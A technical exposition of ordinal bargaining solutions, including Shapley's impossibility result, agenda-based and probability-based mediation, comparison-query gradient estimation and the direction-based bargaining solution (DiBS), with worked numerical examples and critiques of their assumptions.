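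In the cake example, each of these outcomes splits the cake equally between two agents and gives the third nothing. The agents' answers do not depend on how anyone measures utility. If agent 1's utility were the square root of its share, its sequence would be 0, 0.707, 0.5, 0.612 and so on. These are the square roots of the same shares, so each agent would still get a third of the cake. The Nash solution would give agent 1 20%, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution about 17%.

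The mediator must still know which outcomes are feasible and how each agent ranks them all, including the disagreement outcome. It must also locate points of indifference accurately, which takes many comparisons. The solution ignores attitudes to risk, so it suits choices among guaranteed outcomes better than choices among gambles.

Vidal-Puga shows that three agents can also approach this solution by making offers to one another. Two of them negotiate a provisional agreement, and the third can make a counter-proposal to either one. The agents can renegotiate up to a fixed number of rounds. For the cake, the game has an equilibrium that gives the agents (1/2, 0, 1/2) with one round, (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) with two and (3/8, 1/4, 3/8) with three. The shares approach one third as the number of rounds grows. The equilibrium is unique only under two assumptions about what agents do when indifferent.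 The agents also have to know one another's preferences, so the game does not solve the mediator's information problem.

### More agents and the choice between ordinal solutions

With more than three agents, a point can have several ground points. Choosing one arbitrarily would be unfair, and averaging them would make the result depend on the utility scales. Safra and Samet instead give each agent its smallest utility among the ground points if the current point is below the frontier, and its largest if the current point is above. A monotone transformation doesn't change which value is smallest or largest, so the procedure is still ordinal. Safra and Samet prove that a ground point always exists and that the resulting sequence converges to an efficient point.

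When n agents divide a cake and utilities equal shares, the ground point is unique and each value in the sequence is

xₖ₊₁ = (1 − xₖ)/(n − 1).

For four agents this gives 0, 0.333, 0.222, 0.259 and so on, approaching 1/4. With n agents, the distance from an equal split shrinks by a factor of n − 1 at each step. With two agents that factor is 1, so the distance stays the same and the sequence keeps alternating between (0, 0) and (1, 1), two of the four points that the impossibility result leaves.

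With three or more agents, a mediator who uses only the order of preferences has many solutions to choose from. Samet and Safra (2005), in *A family of ordinal solutions to bargaining problems with many players*, construct a continuum of ordinal solutions that are all efficient, symmetric and individually rational, so the mediator needs some other reason to choose one.

*Nash Bargaining in Ordinal Environments* (Kıbrıs, 2004) adapts Nash's axioms for three agents. It keeps efficiency and symmetry unchanged and extends invariance to all monotone transformations of each agent's utility. But no solution satisfies these three axioms together with Nash's full independence axiom.

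Shapley's solution violates independence. Suppose three agents divide 24 units and the solution gives each of them 8. Kıbrıs removes some divisions in which agent 1 gets less than either of the others, so that when agent 1 gets nothing, the other two can have only 10 each instead of 12. The equal division is still feasible, but the solution now gives agent 1 a utility above 9. This happens because the construction used the removed division (0, 12, 12) as a reference point, even though it was not the chosen outcome.

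Kıbrıs therefore weakens the independence axiom. Under the weaker axiom, removing outcomes must leave the solution unchanged only if the solution itself, the disagreement point and all the efficient reference points used in the construction remain available. Shapley's solution is the only one that satisfies this axiom and the other three.

The proof resembles Nash's. Monotone transformations can give any problem the same reference points as the cake, with Shapley's solution at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Combining the transformed feasible set with the versions that exchange the agents produces a larger, symmetric set, in which efficiency and symmetry require the solution (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The transformed set contains this point and all the reference points, so the weakened independence axiom requires the same solution there.

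This is a good argument for Shapley's solution if the reference points matter to the agents. Someone who sees these points only as steps in a calculation has less reason to accept an axiom that protects them.

### Extra structure for two agents

With only two agents, the mediator needs some information besides their rankings, but it need not be utilities. It can be distances between outcomes, or quantities of goods and budgets. Zhang and Zhang use the logical relations between the agents' demands.

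In Zhang and Zhang's example, a couple is planning next year's budget. The husband wants a new car first, then a domestic holiday. The wife wants a trip to Europe, then a new kitchen, then to avoid a loan. They cannot take two holidays, and they cannot afford both the car and the trip without borrowing. Zhang and Zhang's solution keeps each side's highest priorities as long as they are consistent, so the couple buys the car, goes to Europe and takes out a loan. The mediator must know both lists of demands, their order of priority and which demands conflict. The method suits choices between separate items better than dividing a cake.

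### Settling issues gradually

Many negotiations settle issues one after another, as when business partners divide their profits every quarter. *Bargaining with an agenda* (O'Neill, Samet and colleagues, 2004) shows that this sequence provides enough extra information for an ordinal solution with any number of agents, including two.

An agenda can be modeled as a feasible set that grows over time. Let f(u) be the earliest time at which the utilities u are feasible, so the frontier at time t consists of the points with f(u) = t. Each agreement is the disagreement point for the next stage.

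Suppose the current agreement at time t is u, and let fᵢ be the partial derivative of f with respect to agent i's utility. After a short time Δt, the agents can share gains Δuᵢ that satisfy, to a first approximation,

Σᵢ fᵢΔuᵢ = Δt.

The Nash solution maximises the product of the gains Δuᵢ. Since the fᵢ are fixed, it also maximises the product of the terms fᵢΔuᵢ. These terms have a fixed sum, so their product is largest when they are all equal. With n agents, each term is Δt/n, which gives Δuᵢ = Δt/(nfᵢ). Dividing by Δt and letting the step shrink to zero gives the differential equation

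duᵢ/dt = 1/(nfᵢ).

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution leads to the same equation. If agent i received the whole benefit of the step, its gain would be Δt/fᵢ. The solution gives every agent the same fraction c of its largest possible gain. Substituting these gains into the constraint gives ncΔt = Δt, so c = 1/n and again Δuᵢ = Δt/(nfᵢ). The two solutions differ only because the frontier is curved, and over a very short step it is almost straight.

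The earlier cake example shows the convergence when the cake arrives in equal instalments. A's utility is its share, and B's is the square root of its share. The table gives A's final share when the mediator applies one of the two solutions to each instalment.

| Instalments | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.618 |
| 2 | 0.607 | 0.578 |
| 10 | 0.532 | 0.526 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.5 |

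B's risk aversion makes less and less difference as the instalments get smaller. In the limit, each agent gets half of every new piece, as if B's utility equalled its share.

This happens because any smooth monotone transformation is almost affine over a small enough range. If a transformation doubles agent i's utility gains near the current agreement, it also halves fᵢ, so the agent's rate of gain in the equation doubles and the physical agreement stays the same. O'Neill and colleagues derive ordinality from five axioms, which are efficiency, symmetry, invariance to affine transformations, a continuity condition and time consistency. Time consistency means that restarting from any interim agreement leads to the same later agreements. Only the solution given by the equation satisfies all five axioms, and it is invariant to all smooth monotone transformations.

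Shapley's impossibility result does not apply because a transformation would now have to leave every intermediate frontier unchanged too. The transformation used above leaves u₁ + u₂ = 1 unchanged, but it moves the ends of the half-cake frontier from (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) to (0.25, 0) and (0, 0.75).

The drawback is that the outcome depends on the agenda. Suppose the final frontier is u₁ + u₂ = 1, but only the points on or below the line from (0.75, 0) to (0, 0.25) are available in the first stage. Both solutions pick the midpoint, (0.375, 0.125). The second stage adds a total gain of 0.5, which the agents share equally, so they end at (0.625, 0.375). If the first-stage line instead runs from (0.25, 0) to (0, 0.75), they end at (0.375, 0.625). Whoever sets the agenda can therefore favour one side, even if the mediator is neutral at every step.

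The mediator must know the agenda, the starting agreement and how the agents rank the agreements available at each stage. It can measure the small gains on any smooth scale that fits an agent's ranking, so it doesn't need to ask the agents about lotteries. The equation depends on the order in which the feasible sets become available, but not on the exact dates.

### Proposals that both sides are likely to accept

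A mediator may know each agent's ranking but not the least that the agent will accept. Bastianello and LiCalzi (2019), in *The Probability to Reach an Agreement as a Foundation for Axiomatic Bargaining*, study a mediator who can make one proposal to two agents. Each agent accepts if the proposal meets a private threshold, and if either refuses, there is no agreement. The mediator chooses the proposal that both are most likely to accept.

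Let P₁(a) and P₂(a) be the mediator's estimates of the probability that each agent accepts proposal a. If the thresholds are independent, the probability of an agreement is

P₁(a)P₂(a).

This is the Nash product with probabilities in place of utility gains. Unlike the product of two utilities, it has a plain meaning. A monotone transformation of an agent's utility does not affect it, because the mediator assigns the probabilities directly to the outcomes.

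In the cake example, the mediator assumes that the smallest share each agent will accept is equally likely to be anything from none of the cake to all of it. Agent 1 then accepts a share x with probability x, and agent 2 accepts the rest with probability 1 − x. The probability that both accept, x(1 − x), is largest at x = 1/2, where it is only 1/4.

Now suppose the mediator learns that agent 1's threshold is at least as high as agent 2's, but still considers all remaining combinations equally likely. The separate acceptance probabilities become x² and 1 − x², and their product is largest at x ≈ 0.707. But the thresholds are no longer independent, so the product is not the true probability of an agreement. For x of at least 1/2, the true probability is (3x − 1)(1 − x), which reaches its maximum of 1/3 at x = 2/3.

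The acceptance probabilities x² and 1 − x² equal the transformed utilities in Shapley's example. When the acceptance probabilities changed from x and 1 − x to these values, the proposal moved without contradiction because the change reflected new information about what the agents would accept.

Other forms of dependence lead to other solutions. Suppose one agent accepts a proposal with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.6. If their decisions are independent, both accept with probability 0.48. With the strongest possible positive dependence, the less willing agent accepts only when the other does, so both accept with probability 0.6. The mediator should then maximise the smaller of the two probabilities, which corresponds to the egalitarian solution of equalising utility gains. With the strongest possible negative dependence, both accept with probability 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4.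 The mediator should then maximise the sum of the two probabilities, as in the relative utilitarian solution that Peitler defends.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does not fit this model in general. If the pairs of acceptance probabilities form the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the solution selects (1/2, 1/2). If they form the smaller set with corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, 0), it selects (1/3, 2/3). Both points are feasible in both sets, so a mediator who always chose the more likely agreement could not prefer (1/2, 1/2) in the first set and (1/3, 2/3) in the second.

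The mediator's estimates replace the missing utilities, so the quality of the recommendation depends on them. Bastianello and LiCalzi suggest basing them on the agents' claims, social norms and precedents. To quantify this evidence, the mediator can compare each proposal with a lottery between the agent's best realistic outcome, which the agent would certainly accept, and disagreement, which the agent would certainly refuse. If the proposal seems as likely to be accepted as the outcome of a lottery with a 70% chance of the best outcome, its acceptance probability is 0.7. The mediator must also judge how the two agents' thresholds are related.

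These estimates, unlike utilities, can take the stakes into account. If a cake is worth one euro to one risk-neutral agent and 1,000 euros to the other, the Nash solution still divides it equally. A mediator who believes this difference affects what the agents will accept can propose a different division. This fits Roth and Malouf's experiments, in which players reached different agreements when they knew each other's prizes.

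However, a proposal that is likely to succeed is not necessarily fair. In the example with dependent thresholds, agent 1 gets two thirds of the cake only because the mediator believes that agent 1 will insist on more.

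## Estimating preferred directions from yes-or-no answers

To learn which way an agent wants a proposal to move, a mediator can suggest small changes and ask whether the agent prefers them. Gupta and colleagues propose this method, with "yes", "no" and "indifferent" as the only answers. Each answer reveals very little, so the main issue is how many questions the mediator must ask to find a usable direction.

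Let ℓ be the agent's cost, x the current proposal, v a change of length one and h a small step. Then

ℓ(x + hv) − ℓ(x) ≈ h ∇ℓ(x)·v.

The product ∇ℓ(x)·v is the slope of the cost in direction v. The agent says yes if the slope is negative, so the mediator learns the sign of the slope but not its size. The mediator then knows that the preferred direction lies within 90° of v after a yes, or within 90° of −v after a no.

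At x = y = 1, the earlier agent with cost x² + 4y² refuses an increase of 0.1 in x and accepts a decrease of 0.1 in y. It also accepts the increase in x if y falls by 0.05, but not if y falls by only 0.02. A unit of y therefore matters between two and five times as much to this agent as a unit of x. The true ratio is 4, and further questions would narrow the range. With two issues, each answer can halve the range of possible directions, so ten answers can narrow it from 360° to about 0.35°. With 50 issues, there are far more directions to tell apart.

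### Averaging random changes

The simplest method for many issues comes from a different field. Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, wanted to find the smallest alteration that makes an image classifier give a wrong label, when the attacker sees only the label. Gupta and colleagues use the same estimator in an experiment on stock portfolios. For a mediator it works as follows:

1. Draw a random change u, whose n components are independent standard normal numbers.
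2. Ask whether the agent prefers the proposal after a small step along u.
3. Record u if the answer is yes, and −u if it is no.
4. Repeat this m times and average the recorded vectors. The average points roughly in the preferred direction.

To find the error, split each u into a part along the true preferred direction and a part across it. The part along it is a standard normal number z. The mediator reverses u whenever z is negative, so the recorded value is |z|, which averages √(2/π), or about 0.80. The other n − 1 components are independent of z, so reversing u leaves them with mean zero. After m answers, the average of each has a standard deviation of 1/√m, and together they have a typical length of √((n − 1)/m). The angle θ between the estimate and the true direction therefore satisfies

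tan θ ≈ √((n − 1)/m) / √(2/π) = √(π(n − 1)/(2m)).

For n = 50, the error is about 15° after 1,000 answers and 5° after 10,000. Halving a small error takes four times as many answers.

Cheng and colleagues also tried looking for a direction consistent with all the answers instead of averaging them. In their experiments, this method took about as many questions as the simple average.

### Choosing questions in the light of earlier answers

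The mediator learns less from random questions as its estimate improves. An estimate 5° away from the agent's preferred direction already predicts the right answer for about 97% of random changes. The mediator learns more by asking about changes roughly perpendicular to its current estimate, where the answer is still uncertain.

Karabag, Neary and Topcu (2021), in *Smooth Convex Optimization using Sub-Zeroth-Order Oracles*, keep track of a cone that contains every direction still possible. In each round the mediator asks about n mutually perpendicular changes, one of them along the cone's axis. Each answer about a change perpendicular to the axis cuts the cone in half. The mediator then encloses the remaining piece in a new, narrower cone. If γ is the angle between the axis and the edge of the cone, each round multiplies sin γ by at most √((n − 1)/n). For n = 50 this guarantees a reduction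 of only about 1%, because the new circular cone again includes most of the directions the cuts removed. But the same bound holds in every round, so the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy.

Chenyi Zhang and Tongyang Li found a cheaper method in 2024, which works like the two-issue example. The mediator first asks for the sign of the slope on each issue. It then finds an issue whose slope is close to the steepest, by asking about changes that trade one issue against another. Finally, it measures the ratio of every other slope to that one by repeated halving. Richtárik and Mahran (2026), in *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle*, give an exact count for their version of this method:

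2n − 1 + (n − 1)⌈log₂(8√n/e)⌉,

where e is the largest possible distance between the estimated and true directions, both scaled to length one. The table shows what the three methods require for 50 issues when every answer gives the correct sign.

| Method | Error of 15° | Error of 5° | Error of 0.5° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,100 | 10,100 | 1,010,000 |
| Cone | 6,700 | 12,100 | 23,500 |
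| Ratios of slopes | 491 | 589 | 736 |

The figures for random changes refer to the typical error, and the others refer to the guaranteed maximum error. The cone method may need twice as many comparisons as shown, for a reason explained below.

*Gradient Testing and Estimation by Comparisons* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a longer paper that grew out of Zhang and Li's note, reduces the number of questions from order n log(n/e) to order n log(1/e). The mediator first asks the agent about n random, mutually perpendicular changes, reverses those the agent refuses, and averages the results to get a rough direction. The mediator then uses this direction as the reference for measuring ratios. In tests with 50 dimensions and a permitted error of 0.2 (about 11°), the method used about 460 questions and had an average error of 0.007, or 0.4°.

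There is little room for further improvement. Each answer has two possible values, so k answers can distinguish at most 2ᵏ directions. Covering all directions in n dimensions to within a small error e requires at least about (1/e)ⁿ⁻¹ distinct directions, so k must be at least about (n − 1)log₂(1/e). For 50 issues and an error of 5°, this is about 170 questions.

Even 170 questions would exhaust most people, and the mediator needs a new direction from every agent each time the proposal moves. Tao and colleagues also describe a test of whether an old direction is still accurate. The number of questions in the test does not depend on the number of issues, but the version they analyse takes 3,516, so a new estimate takes fewer questions unless there are several hundred issues. These methods are more plausible when software answers for the agent. Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *First-Order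 Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles*, note that language models can now imitate people's comparisons at a much lower cost.

### Finding an agent's preferred state

DiBS also requires each agent's preferred state, the outcome the agent would choose if it decided alone. If the agent cannot name this state, the mediator can find it with the same questions. With one issue, the mediator can repeatedly halve the range, as with the lottery questions. If the agent wants to go lower from the middle of the range, its preferred state is in the lower half.

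With several issues, the mediator estimates the preferred direction at the centre of the region that might contain the agent's favourite outcome. If the agent's cost is convex, every better outcome lies within 90° of that direction, so the mediator can discard the other half of the region. Karabag and colleagues enclose the remaining half in an ellipsoid and repeat the process from its centre. For smooth convex costs, theirs was the first comparison-based method with a proven bound on the number of questions that grows only as a power of n, the number of issues. The bound is of order n⁴, ignoring logarithms, because the method estimates about n² directions and asks about n² questions for each. For 50 issues, getting within a thousandth of the largest possible cost difference could take over three billion questions.

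Later methods need far fewer. Their bounds often use A = LR²/ε, where L limits how quickly the gradient of the cost can change, R is the distance from the starting proposal to the favourite, and ε is the excess cost the mediator will tolerate.

| Method | Order of the number of questions | Value for n = 50, A = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cones and ellipsoids, Karabag and colleagues | n⁴ | 6,250,000 |
| Steps along the preferred direction, Zhang and Li | nA | 5,000 |
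| Discarding parts of the region, Zhang and Li | n² | 2,500 |
| Steps with a memory of past directions, Richtárik and Mahran | n√A | 500 |

These orders omit constants and logarithms, so the last column is useful only for comparing the methods. Richtárik and Mahran's method would estimate 100 directions in this example, using 1,079 questions for each. After each estimate, it searches along the new direction and then across a plane that also contains the sum of all the directions so far. Apart from logarithms, no method can improve on n√A when A is between 32 and n². But for A = 100, the search in the plane has to find the lowest cost to within about 5 × 10⁻²³ of LR². No human agent could make such fine comparisons, and ordinary computer arithmetic may not be precise enough either.

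Bounds stated in terms of cost also have a conceptual problem, because a monotone transformation of the cost changes L and A but not the agent's answers. Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, avoid this by not using a cost function. They define the preferred direction as the one perpendicular to the surface of outcomes that the agent finds equally good, and they measure success by the distance ε from that surface to the agent's favourites. Under convexity and regularity conditions on the preferences, their method needs on the order of nD²/ε² questions, ignoring logarithms, where D is the initial distance to the favourites. The method suits a mediator who has no reason to assume a particular cost function.

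### Steps that are too large or too small

All these counts assume that each answer gives the correct sign of the slope. If the step is too large, it may overshoot the outcomes the agent likes, and the agent will refuse it even though the direction is right. The agent with cost x² + 4y² at x = y = 1 wants a lower y. It accepts any cut smaller than 2 but refuses a cut of 2.5, which would raise its cost from 5 to 10.

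When the cost is convex, only refusals can mislead in this way. If the agent prefers the new outcome, its cost must already be falling at the start of the step. Karabag and colleagues therefore have the mediator ask about the opposite change as well, which at most doubles the number of questions. If the agent accepts either change, the sign of the slope is certain. If it refuses both, the slope in that direction is at most Lh/2, and the mediator can try a smaller h. In trading, one of the two opposite offers would hurt the party making it, so *Sequential Resource Trading Using Comparison-Based Gradient Estimation* (Murthy, Karabag and Topcu, 2024) uses single offers and widens the cone to allow for mistakes.

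Very small steps would remedy this, but the agent must be able to notice them. For the 589-question estimate in the table, Richtárik and Mahran's guarantee requires steps of at most about 1/32,000 of the distance between the proposal and the agent's favourite. If a settlement is €100,000 away from what a party wants, the mediator would have to ask about changes of about €3. The guarantee covers the worst case, so larger steps will often work. For convex preferences, Scheinberg and Xiong give a way to search for a suitable step size that adds only a logarithmic factor to the number of questions.

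### Inconsistent answers and near-indifference

Suppose each answer is correct with probability p, whatever the question, and errors are independent. In the method of random changes, wrong answers multiply the average's component along the preferred direction by 2p − 1 but leave the noise in the other directions unchanged. To keep the same accuracy, the mediator needs 1/(2p − 1)² times as many questions. If p = 0.75, this is four times as many, or about 40,000 for an error of 5° with 50 issues.

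The method of ratios is more sensitive to errors, because one wrong answer can make the halving procedure choose the wrong interval. The usual remedy is to repeat each question and take the majority answer. With p = 0.75, repeating each of the 589 questions about 50 times gives a 95% chance that every majority is right. That requires about 30,000 questions, which removes most of the method's advantage. Repetition also fails if the agent remembers its first answer and sticks to it. Asking about new random changes avoids that problem.

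In 2021, Saha, Koren and Mansour proved a bound of order nA/(p − 1/2)² for finding a preferred state when p is fixed. Richtárik and Mahran's method with majority votes improves the dependence on A to √A.

Real agents probably make more mistakes when two outcomes are nearly equally good. In the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, the odds of a correct answer grow exponentially with the difference in utility. Suppose an agent is right 75% of the time about a change. If the mediator asks nine times, the majority answer is right 95% of the time. If the change is a tenth as large, the agent is right less than 53% of the time, and the mediator has to ask about 900 times for the same accuracy.

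Smaller steps therefore reduce the error from curvature but make the answers less reliable. Chen and colleagues worked out the best compromise for estimating the comparison gradient, their term for how fast the probability of preferring a nearby outcome moves away from one half. To reduce the curvature error to ε, the step h must be proportional to ε. The random error after m questions is of order n/(h√m), so reducing it to ε as well requires m to be of order n²/ε⁴. Halving the error then takes sixteen times as many questions. If the curvature itself changes smoothly, the steps can be larger and m need only be of order n²/ε³. Chen and colleagues proved that no comparison-based method can improve on these orders. Saha, Koren and Mansour's later paper, *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences* (2022), addresses the search for a preferred state with errors of this kind.

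The mediator can also learn things from these errors that perfect answers would not reveal. Suppose the agent is a union and a randomly chosen member answers each question. Half the members lose 3 from each unit of a change and the other half gain 1, so the change is harmful on average. If the losses were 1 and the gains 3, it would be beneficial. Members who never make mistakes would give the same answers in both cases, so the mediator could not tell whether the change helps or harms the union on average. If members make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, the proportion of yes answers differs between the two cases.

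For a single agent, the comparison gradient equals the cost gradient times an unknown positive constant. The mediator therefore learns how the strength of the agent's preference varies between proposals, which it could not learn from a direction oracle. The unknown constant only changes the unit of utility, so it would not prevent the mediator from computing the Nash solution. But this works only if the same cost governs both the agent's mistakes and its choices between lotteries. An agent may confuse two outcomes because they are hard to compare, even when it has a lot at stake.

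## The direction-based bargaining solution

A mediator that knows the agents' preferred directions still has to combine them into one change to the proposal. The simplest method is to add them, but then the outcome can depend entirely on the mediator's initial proposal. DiBS avoids this by also using the distance from the current proposal to each agent's preferred state.

### Adding the directions

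Let vⁱ(x) be agent i's preferred direction at the proposal x, scaled to length one, or zero if x is the agent's preferred state. The simple rule moves the proposal from x to

x + α Σᵢ vⁱ(x),

where α is a small step size. Every agent pulls with the same strength, so no agent can gain influence by reporting larger utilities.

In the line example, with costs x² and (1 − x)², agent 1 pulls towards 0 and agent 2 pulls equally hard towards 1, so the pulls cancel at every x between 0 and 1. A mediator who starts at 0.9 stays there, where agent 1's cost is 0.81 and agent 2's is 0.01. Gupta and colleagues use this example to argue that the rule can be unfair. They add that two earlier methods, which look for changes that both agents welcome, also stay where they start, because no such change exists on the line.

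The rule is older than this criticism, and most of the work on it concerns voting. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, in *The relationship between the normalized gradient addition mechanism and quadratic voting*, compare it with another voting method that gives each person a quadratic budget, which means the squares of their changes across issues can add up to no more than a fixed amount. If the budget is small, each person does best by moving in their preferred direction, so adding everyone's changes is the same as adding unit directions. Chung and Duggan (2018), in *Directional equilibria*, study the points where these unit directions cancel out.

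*Iterative Local Voting for Collective Decision-making in Continuous Spaces* (Garg, Kamble and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier work showing that directional equilibria exist under mild conditions and are Pareto efficient, but notes that it is an open question whether the rule generally reaches one. Garg and colleagues study a version in which randomly chosen voters move the proposal one at a time, by smaller and smaller steps. Under some continuity conditions, if this process converges, it converges to a directional equilibrium.

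The process does provably converge when each voter's cost is the distance to their ideal outcome. The gradient of a distance has length one everywhere except at the ideal, so here the unit direction contains the whole gradient. Adding unit directions then amounts to reducing the sum of the distances, and the process converges to the outcome that minimises this sum.

This explains the failure on the line. The distances from x to the two preferred states are x and 1 − x, which add up to 1 everywhere between them, so the rule cannot reduce the sum. With three agents whose preferred states are 0, 0.1 and 1, the sum of the distances has a single minimum at 0.1, the median. The rule now gives the same answer from any starting point, but it would give that answer even if the third agent's preferred state were 0.2 or 50.

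### Weighting by distance

DiBS multiplies each direction by the distance from the current proposal to that agent's preferred state x*ⁱ:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + αₖ Σᵢ ‖xₖ − x*ⁱ‖ vⁱ(xₖ).

In the update for the Nash solution, an agent has more influence on the proposal the less it has gained over disagreement. DiBS instead gives an agent more influence the further the proposal is from the agent's preferred outcome, a distance the mediator can measure without seeing any utilities.

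On the line, one pull has size x and points towards 0, and the other has size 1 − x and points towards 1. The table starts at x = 0.9 and uses a constant step size of 0.1.

| Step | Proposal | Agent 1's pull towards 0 | Agent 2's pull towards 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.756 | 0.756 | 0.244 |
| 3 | 0.705 | 0.705 | 0.295 |
| 10 | 0.543 | 0.543 | 0.457 |
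| Limit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The distance to 0.5 shrinks by a fifth at every step, and the mediator reaches the same outcome from any starting point.

The outcome is the midpoint of the two preferred states, which is an instance of a general pattern. Suppose each agent's cost depends only on the distance from its preferred state and rises with that distance. The agent's preferred direction then points straight at x*ⁱ, and multiplying it by the distance gives exactly x*ⁱ − x. With N agents, the update becomes

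xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + αₖN(x̄ − xₖ),

where x̄ is the average of the preferred states. The proposal moves straight towards this average and stops there. For the three agents with preferred states 0, 0.1 and 1, DiBS returns about 0.367, compared with 0.1 for the simple rule. The third agent now has much more influence, and would gain still more by claiming a more distant preferred state.

When there is only one issue, an agent whose cost rises on both sides of its preferred state always wants to move towards that state. DiBS then always returns the average of the preferred states, which the mediator could compute without knowing the agents' directions.

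The directions matter when there are several issues and an agent cares about some more than others. Suppose agent 1's cost is ½(x₁² + 100x₂²) and agent 2's is half the squared distance from (0.707, 0.222). Agent 1 prefers the state (0, 0) and cares far more about the second issue than the first. The average of the preferred states is about (0.354, 0.111), but DiBS settles at about (0.388, 0.003). Agent 1 gets almost exactly what it wants on the second issue and concedes a little more on the first than it would at the average.

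| Outcome | Agent 1's cost | Agent 2's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Average, (0.354, 0.111) | 0.679 | 0.069 |
| DiBS, (0.388, 0.003) | 0.075 | 0.075 |

Compared with the average, agent 1's cost falls by almost 90% while agent 2's rises by less than 10%. The two costs are nearly equal at the DiBS outcome only by coincidence. Doubling agent 1's cost function would make its cost about twice agent 2's without changing the outcome.

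### The theorems and their assumptions

A fixed point of DiBS is a proposal where the weighted directions add up to zero, so the update leaves it unchanged. Gupta and colleagues state the following results.

| Result | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| Every fixed point is Pareto stationary. | Differentiable costs |
| The proposals stay within a bounded region. | Convex, twice differentiable costs |
| A fixed point exists. | As above, with a convex outcome space whose Pareto optimal points lie in its interior |
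| From any starting point, DiBS converges to the set of fixed points. | As above, with strongly convex and smooth costs and suitably shrinking steps |
| Monotone transformations of the costs do not change the solution. | Transformations with a positive derivative |
| Changing the order of the agents does not change the solution. | None |
| The solution satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. | Only one fixed point |

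A strongly convex cost curves upwards by at least a fixed amount μ in every direction. A smooth cost has a gradient that changes at a rate of at most L.

The first result follows directly from the update. The preferred direction is the negative gradient divided by its length, so at a fixed point

Σᵢ (‖x − x*ⁱ‖ / ‖∇ℓⁱ(x)‖) ∇ℓⁱ(x) = 0.

A state is Pareto stationary if some weighted average of the agents' gradients is zero there. The factors in front of the gradients are never negative, so dividing them by their sum turns them into the weights of such an average. If x is some agent's preferred state, that agent's gradient is zero, and giving that gradient all the weight makes the average zero.

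When the costs are strictly convex, such a point is also Pareto optimal. Strict convexity makes it the only outcome that minimises the weighted sum of the costs. Any other outcome that was no worse for any agent would have a sum at least as low, so no such outcome exists.

Pareto stationarity is a weak guarantee on its own. At x = 0.9 in the line example, the two gradients are 1.8 and −0.2, and weights of 0.1 and 0.9 make them cancel. Suitable weights exist for every x between 0 and 1, so every outcome is Pareto stationary. The simple rule's fixed points are Pareto stationary for the same reason. The case for DiBS over the simple rule therefore depends on which Pareto stationary point it selects.

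Monotone transformations of an agent's cost have no effect because they leave both of the mediator's inputs unchanged. The agent's preferred directions stay the same, as in the impossibility proof for direction oracles, and so does its lowest-cost outcome. DiBS therefore takes the same steps and returns 0.5 whether agent 1's cost on the line is x² or x⁴. This also extends the convergence result slightly, because DiBS must converge with x⁴ if it converges with x², even though x⁴ is too flat near 0 to be strongly convex.

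The convergence theorem requires step sizes whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum, such as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The first condition lets the proposal travel as far as necessary, and the second shrinks the steps quickly enough to keep DiBS close to a smooth path. The theorem does not limit how long convergence takes. On the line, a constant step size of 0.1 brings the proposal from 0.9 to 0.543 in ten steps. With step sizes of 0.1, 0.1/2, 0.1/3 and so on, which satisfy both conditions, the proposal is still at about 0.586 after 1,000 steps. Gupta and colleagues leave the speed of convergence to future work.

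### Disagreement, units and removed outcomes

The line example also shows some limits of DiBS that Gupta and colleagues do not discuss. Each check below uses only the fact that, on a line, DiBS returns the average of the preferred states.

The DiBS update does not use the disagreement point. Suppose agent 1 has a good alternative to an agreement, so its disagreement cost is 0.16 instead of 1. It will then accept only outcomes with x² ≤ 0.16, or x ≤ 0.4. The directions and preferred states have not changed, so DiBS still returns 0.5. Agent 1's cost there is 0.25, so it would do better without an agreement. The Nash solution moves to about 0.221 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to about 0.236, because both depend on the disagreement point.

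A mediator can partly repair this with comparison queries. It can ask each agent which outcomes are at least as good as disagreement, then restrict the outcome space to those both accept, which here are the values from 0 to 0.4. Agent 2's favourite among these is 0.4, so DiBS returns 0.2, which both agents prefer to disagreement. If costs are convex and depend only on distance, this repair always gives an individually rational outcome, because the set of acceptable outcomes is then convex and contains the average of any points in it. Gupta and colleagues' theorems do not cover this modified method.

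The outcome DiBS selects also depends on how the mediator measures the decision. Suppose x is the side of a square plot of land, in hundreds of metres, and agent 1 prefers a side of 0 while agent 2 prefers a side of 100 metres. DiBS selects a side of 50 metres, or an area of a quarter of a hectare. If the mediator instead describes the plots by their area in hectares, y = x², the preferred states are 0 and 1, and DiBS selects half a hectare. That plot has a side of about 70.7 metres, even though the agents' preferences over the plots are the same.

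In the second case, agent 1's cost is 0.5 and agent 2's is about 0.086. The set of possible cost pairs and the disagreement costs are symmetric between the agents, so Nash's symmetry axiom would require equal costs. Gupta and colleagues prove the weaker property that the order in which the mediator lists the agents does not affect the solution. DiBS has this property in both descriptions of the plot.

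With one issue, changing from metres to feet doesn't affect the outcome, because the average scales with the units. With several issues, changing the units of one of them can affect it. Suppose three agents have preferred states (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each agent's cost is the squared distance from its preferred state. DiBS returns the average, (0.333, 0.333). If the mediator instead measures the second issue in millimetres rather than centimetres, its values become ten times as large. The fixed-point equation then gives about (0.03, 0.49) in the original units, so the second agent, the only one who wants a high value on the first issue, loses almost all its influence.

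DiBS avoids Shapley's impossibility result for two agents by using distances between outcomes as extra information, so its solution depends on how those distances are measured. This is reasonable when the distances have an agreed meaning, such as kilometres on a map. In a negotiation over salary and holidays, somebody must decide how many euros are equivalent in distance to one day off, and that decision affects who gets what. One possible convention is to divide the distance on each issue by that issue's range, but the agents could then disagree about the range.

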